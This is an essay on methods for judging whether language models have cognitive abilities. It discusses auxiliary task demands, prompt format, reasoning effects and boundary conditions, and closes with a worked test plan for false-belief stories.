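Ullman also argues that revealing failures should outweigh a high average. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is over 99%, yet it has probably memorized the small products, because a general method for multiplying would also work on larger numbers. Ullman adds that researchers should start with a strong presumption that a model lacks theory of mind, since people are quick to see minds where there are none.

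He is right about the average. A memorized table and a general method both predict the 100 successes, so those successes do little to tell them apart. But the argument assumes that a machine with the general method would get 213 × 261 right. A person who knows long multiplication might well get it wrong if they had to answer at once, because it takes nine single-digit products and several additions. These invented figures show how much that matters:

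| Condition | Chance of failure with the general method | Chance of failure with memorized small products | Likelihood ratio for memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer at once | 90% | 100% | 1.1 |
| May write out the steps | 5% | 100% | 20 |

A failure is strong evidence that a system lacks an ability only if a system with that ability would very probably have succeeded under the same conditions. The same wrong answer is therefore almost no evidence in the first row but strong evidence in the second.

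### Judging models by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers often skip this check. Researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence, but seldom consider that it might fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of treating every failure as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", and distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail.

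The first thing to map is what the task demands. In one type of analogy problem, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without tools such as code execution. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet.

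Test-time computational bottlenecks are limits on how much computing a model can do before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers choose. The test question was what was too big when someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars needed larger jars. After a few repetitions the model favored "jars", and after more it favored the right answer, "glow sticks". The weights and the question stayed the same, so the early error doesn't show that the model lacked what it needed to answer correctly.

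Mechanistic interference happens when a model has learned a general method but some other process disrupts it. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small models on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The models formed a circuit that could solve new problems, but memorized answers kept their scores on those problems low until further training removed the memorization. So a model that gives a wrong answer because of memorization may still have learned a general method.

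The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its solution can't be general, however well it performs. They would call a model competent if it learned an unusual but reliable algorithm for addition, but not if it had only memorized a giant table of sums, because the table would fail on new numbers. So they agree with Ullman that competence requires a general method, but disagree about how quickly to infer from a failure that a model doesn't have one.

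Millière and Rathkopf argue that resemblance to people shouldn't be part of the definition of an ability, because then no evidence could ever show that a model has it. One might object that human thought has to be the standard, since it is our only undisputed example of thinking with language. They accept it only as a starting point for the search.

A more serious worry is that auxiliary factors can excuse any failure. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that claims about performance limits need independent evidence, which researchers rarely provide even for people. Millière and Rathkopf's criterion is that a genuine auxiliary demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the ability in question. The first condition is easy to test, but researchers can disagree about the second. For example, GPT-4 missed the step from seeing to knowing in the stories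 by Pi and colleagues. If that step is part of theory of mind, it can't excuse the failure.

### Forty practice trials against none

Unequal preparation can make a model look incapable. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, re-examined earlier work by Yair Lakretz and colleagues on sentences such as "The apples that the boy near the baskets picks are ripe." The verb "picks" must be singular to match "boy", although "apples" and "baskets" are plural. In the earlier studies, people did better than models on such sentences, and the models scored below chance on this pattern.

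But people had done 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models had received only the beginning of a sentence, with no instructions or examples. Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, by putting two or eight correct sentences before each test sentence. These examples used different nouns, verbs and prepositions from the test sentence. Lampinen counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

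Without the added sentences, Chinchilla also did worse than chance in two difficult conditions. With two added sentences, both simpler than the test sentences, it made fewer errors than the trained people in every condition. With eight, its error rate was below 10% in all of them. A version with 7 billion weights also did better than the people. When Lampinen nested the sentences one level deeper, Chinchilla made more errors, but still fewer than people had made on the hardest of the shallower sentences.

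Chinchilla could have been copying the structure of the added sentences, so Lampinen also tried eight sentences without any nesting. Chinchilla still did much better than people on the hardest pattern. The added text seems to have worked mainly by making careful grammar more likely. Text on the internet includes jokes and hurried forum posts, so a model trained on all of it won't necessarily continue a lone sentence correctly.

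Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data. After training, people did not do clearly better than chance when they first saw the hardest patterns. They may have improved with practice, but the trend falls just short of significance (p = 0.063) because only 55 people finished the experiment and each saw the key pattern five times.

The comparison is still imperfect. People read Italian and looked for errors, while the models completed English sentences. Chinchilla was also trained on far more text than any person encounters. But the below-chance score looks like the kind of telling failure Ullman describes, and two ordinary sentences were enough to remove it.

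### Why small models suffer more from the test

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands affect weak models more than strong ones, as they affect younger children more than older ones. They distinguished task demands from difficulty. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while putting the sum into a story about apples changes the task demands.

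One study tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights, all without instruction tuning, on four abilities, using a harder and an easier method for each. For two of the abilities, the models either wrote an answer, which was harder, or chose between given answers. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 comes to mind first. For the other two abilities, predicting words and recognizing grammatical sentences, the models either answered a question about the text, which was harder, or were scored on the probabilities they gave to the text itself.

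For the tests scored as right or wrong, they measured the "demand gap" between the two methods in log odds:

gap = log[easy ÷ (1 − easy)] − log[hard ÷ (1 − hard)]

Here "easy" and "hard" are the model's accuracies with the easier and harder methods. If a small model scores 80% and 50%, the gap is 1.39. If a large model scores 95% and 90%, the gap is 0.75.

The gap shrank significantly with model size for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for trick questions like the one about the coat. The Pythia models, which had much less training data than the others, mostly showed no trend. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. Its gaps in analogies and word prediction shrank as training went on, so the easier methods revealed both abilities earlier.

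Guessing could explain some of this. A model that knows nothing about the coat can still pick the right price from two options half the time, but it will almost never write the right price unaided. It would show a huge demand gap without having any hidden ability. The grammar results avoid this problem because both methods involve two options, though that trend is only just significant (p = 0.046). The word-prediction results are the most convincing because they compare the probability of the same correct word with and without an explicit question.

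An ability may seem to appear suddenly at a certain model size just because models of that size are the first that can cope with the test. A written test is therefore not enough to conclude that a small model lacks a concept and a larger one has acquired it.

### Predicting when reasoning hurts

Letting a model reason before it answers removes one auxiliary factor but can introduce another. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) predicted that reasoning would hurt a model's performance on a task if thinking in words makes people worse at it and if the limitation that causes this also applies to models. They chose six types of task that meet the first condition, three of which also meet the second.

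| Task | Why thinking in words hurts people | Does the limitation apply to models? | Effect of reasoning on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar | The pattern is hard to put into words | Yes | Accuracy fell in 7 of 8 models, by 2 to 23 points |
| Find the same person among five photos | Words can't capture fine differences between faces | Yes | Accuracy fell in all 6 models, by 2 to 14 points |
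| Learn labels for ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | People look for a simple rule | Yes | 3 models needed 2.3 to 4.3 times as many rounds |
| Spot that two statements contradict each other | Explaining how both could be true hides the contradiction | No, since most models did badly even without reasoning | On the largest set, accuracy rose in 3 models (by 2 to 41 points) and fell in 2 (by 4 and 5) |
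| Judge how much water makes two tilted cups spill at the same angle | Imagining the movement works better | No, since models have no experience of moving | No significant change in 5 models |
| Choose the best of four apartments from many facts | People can't keep all the facts in mind | No, since the facts stay in the prompt | Accuracy mostly rose in 2 models, changed little in a third and collapsed in a fourth, which often gave no answer |

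In the vehicle task, one feature predicted the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle also had a unique colour. The prompt included all earlier guesses and the feedback on them, so a model could use the colour to look up the right label. When GPT-4o answered directly, it labelled every vehicle correctly by the second or third round. With reasoning, it stayed at about eight out of ten, which is what following the 80% rule would give. Looking for a general rule made the model worse because the right strategy was to reuse the labels given by earlier feedback.

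The three predictions of harm held up well. However, the paper's most striking figure, a 36-point drop in the grammar task, overstates the effect because it compares the reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o, and these models differ in more than reasoning. The drop within GPT-4o was 23 points.

The evidence that reasoning does no harm in the other three tasks is weaker. Two models got worse at spotting contradictions. The cup task had only 100 problems, so a real drop of several points could have gone unnoticed. Liu, Geng and colleagues say they tried many versions of these three tasks, and their changes to the original experiments may have removed the effect. Still, their approach is better than assuming that a human result does or doesn't carry over to models, because they identify the human limitation behind the result and ask whether a model shares it.

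### Seven conditions and their human counterparts

A boundary condition is a limit on the circumstances in which an ability holds. Before claiming that a model has or lacks an ability, a researcher should know how the result depends on at least seven conditions, some of which have no real equivalent in people.

| Condition | How to vary it | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | Add a space, or separate the letters of a word | None, since people don't receive text as tokens |
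| Frequency in training | Use common and rare names, tasks and answers | Partial, since people also miss typing errors in predictable sentences |
| Format | Compare written answers, multiple choice and probabilities | Yes, since a child may misunderstand how a question is worded |
| Irrelevant context | Add material that has no bearing on the answer | Yes, often with a smaller effect |
| Length | Add more events or more items to remember | Yes, but people reach their limit much sooner |
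| Reasoning allowed | Require an immediate answer, or allow written steps | Yes, such as a time limit or pen and paper |
| Training stage | Compare a base model with its instruction-tuned and reasoning versions | Only a loose one, in age and schooling |

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, list several of these conditions as reasons why a competent model might fail. They add that a missing ability may appear once developers surround a model with software for memory, tools or checking. A claim should therefore specify whether it is about the model alone or the whole system.

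de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, give a sense of how far people and models can differ. They turned classic psychology experiments into text and gave them to six open models in 30 versions each, made by combining three paraphrases with ten layouts. They recorded the models' answers as well as the probabilities of the correct ones. Reasoning was off, because the original experiments made people respond quickly.

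In a test of distraction, the task is to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore the letters around it. When the surrounding letters call for a different response, people are right about 93 to 96% of the time, but the models were right only 40 to 60% of the time. The models were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models may be bad at ignoring things or may have trouble with the idea of a centre. Tokenization could also explain the errors, since a model may receive "BBCBB" as one or two chunks instead of five letters. Putting spaces between the letters would help check this.

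The models, however, remember digits better than people do. People can typically repeat about seven digits in order and five backwards. All six models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, and the smaller ones could reverse 15 to 20 before they began to struggle. A test that uses a long story might therefore be easy for a model but unfair to people.

The task in the third experiment is to use feedback to work out a card-sorting rule that changes from time to time. People get 70 to 80% right, while the models got 27 to 44% and became less accurate as the conversation went on. A model that can hold a long list in its prompt may therefore still use a long history badly. All the human figures come from older studies with different materials, so only large differences between people and models are informative.

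Testing every combination of the seven conditions, with just two settings for each, would take 128 experiments. Varying one condition at a time takes only eight, but it misses combined effects such as the one Hu and Frank found, where format matters more early in training. A reasonable compromise would be a statistical design that covers all seven conditions in 16 experiments, in which the combined effect of any two conditions can't be mistaken for the effect of a single one.

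### A test plan for false belief

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that a model can use what a character has seen or heard to work out where that character will look for something. The claim covers short English stories, and the model may reason before it answers.

The researcher starts with a basic story in which Maya puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Tom moves them to a shelf. The question is where Maya will look first. The table gives four versions of this story and the answers you get by following three simple rules that don't require any idea of belief.

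| What happens | Correct answer | "Where it was first" | "Where it really is" | "People are always mistaken" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom moves the keys while Maya is out | Drawer | Drawer | Shelf | Drawer |
| Maya watches through the window as Tom moves them | Shelf | Drawer | Shelf | Drawer |
| Tom phones Maya to say he has moved them, and she believes him | Shelf | Drawer | Shelf | Drawer |
| Maya watches Tom move them, and he puts them back after she has gone | Shelf | Drawer | Drawer | Shelf |

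Every rule fails on at least two of the four versions. A model that guesses between the two places would get all four right only about 6% of the time (½⁴ = 1/16).

One family of stories isn't enough. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) rejects measures based on a single item and recommends a set of prompts that covers every part of the ability. The researcher might write 200 families with different objects, places and people, and keep them offline. Half of the families should swap the two places, because keys are usually kept in drawers. The set should also include some published false-belief stories for comparison.

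Each story also needs edits that don't change its meaning, such as a paraphrase, a double space, an irrelevant sentence and a different order of answer options. It also needs about 20 runs of the unedited prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

Two controls would help separate belief from other demands. The first asks where the keys are now, which tests whether the model followed the story. The second replaces Maya's belief with a photograph. She photographs the keys in the drawer, Tom moves them, and the question is where they are in the photograph. As with a false belief, the answer depends on an earlier state of the world, but the model doesn't have to track what anyone believes.

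Ullman reports no human answers to his altered stories, so it is hard to know how many would also mislead people. In this plan, 200 people would each read four stories, one of each version, each from a different family. The model would get the same sets, with each story in a separate conversation. Both would receive the same instructions and the same two practice stories, in which nobody is mistaken.

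The score is the share of sets with all four answers right. The human score is a better benchmark than 100%, because someone who gets each story right 95% of the time will get all four right only 81% of the time. With 200 sets each, two scores of around 80% would have to be about 11 points apart for the study to detect the difference reliably.

The researcher should decide in advance how to read the possible results:

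| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| About as good as people on new stories, and stable across the meaning-preserving edits | Supports the claim for stories like these |
| Right when Maya is mistaken, wrong when she sees or hears about the move, and right on both controls | Counts against the claim and suggests a rule such as "where it was first" |
| Right with reasoning, wrong without it | Supports the claim as stated, but not for immediate answers |
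| Wrong about the belief and the photograph | Suggests trouble with keeping track of earlier states, and says little about belief |
| Right on published stories, wrong on equally difficult new ones | Counts against the claim and suggests memorized answers |
| Wrong mainly on stories that people also get wrong | Suggests unclear stories, and counts neither way |

Deciding in advance also makes it harder to explain away a model's failures. If the researcher suspects that the answer format might cause errors, they should plan to test a second format. If the model fails in both, format is no longer a good explanation, and anyone who proposes another auxiliary factor should say how to test it.

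With an open model, the researcher could also look for activations that encode where Maya thinks the keys are, separately from where they really are, and check whether changing those activations changes the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues regard such interventions as the strongest evidence for claims about cognition, but say that little such evidence exists for theory of mind.

Ullman worries that developers can train a model on any published set of systematic variations. The researcher could publish the plan and a few sample stories, keep the rest private, and write new families for each new model. But a model trained on thousands of similar stories might still learn these four patterns without being able to handle a fifth. Later rounds should therefore include kinds of evidence that earlier ones didn't use, such as Maya finding an empty drawer or hearing the keys land on the shelf.
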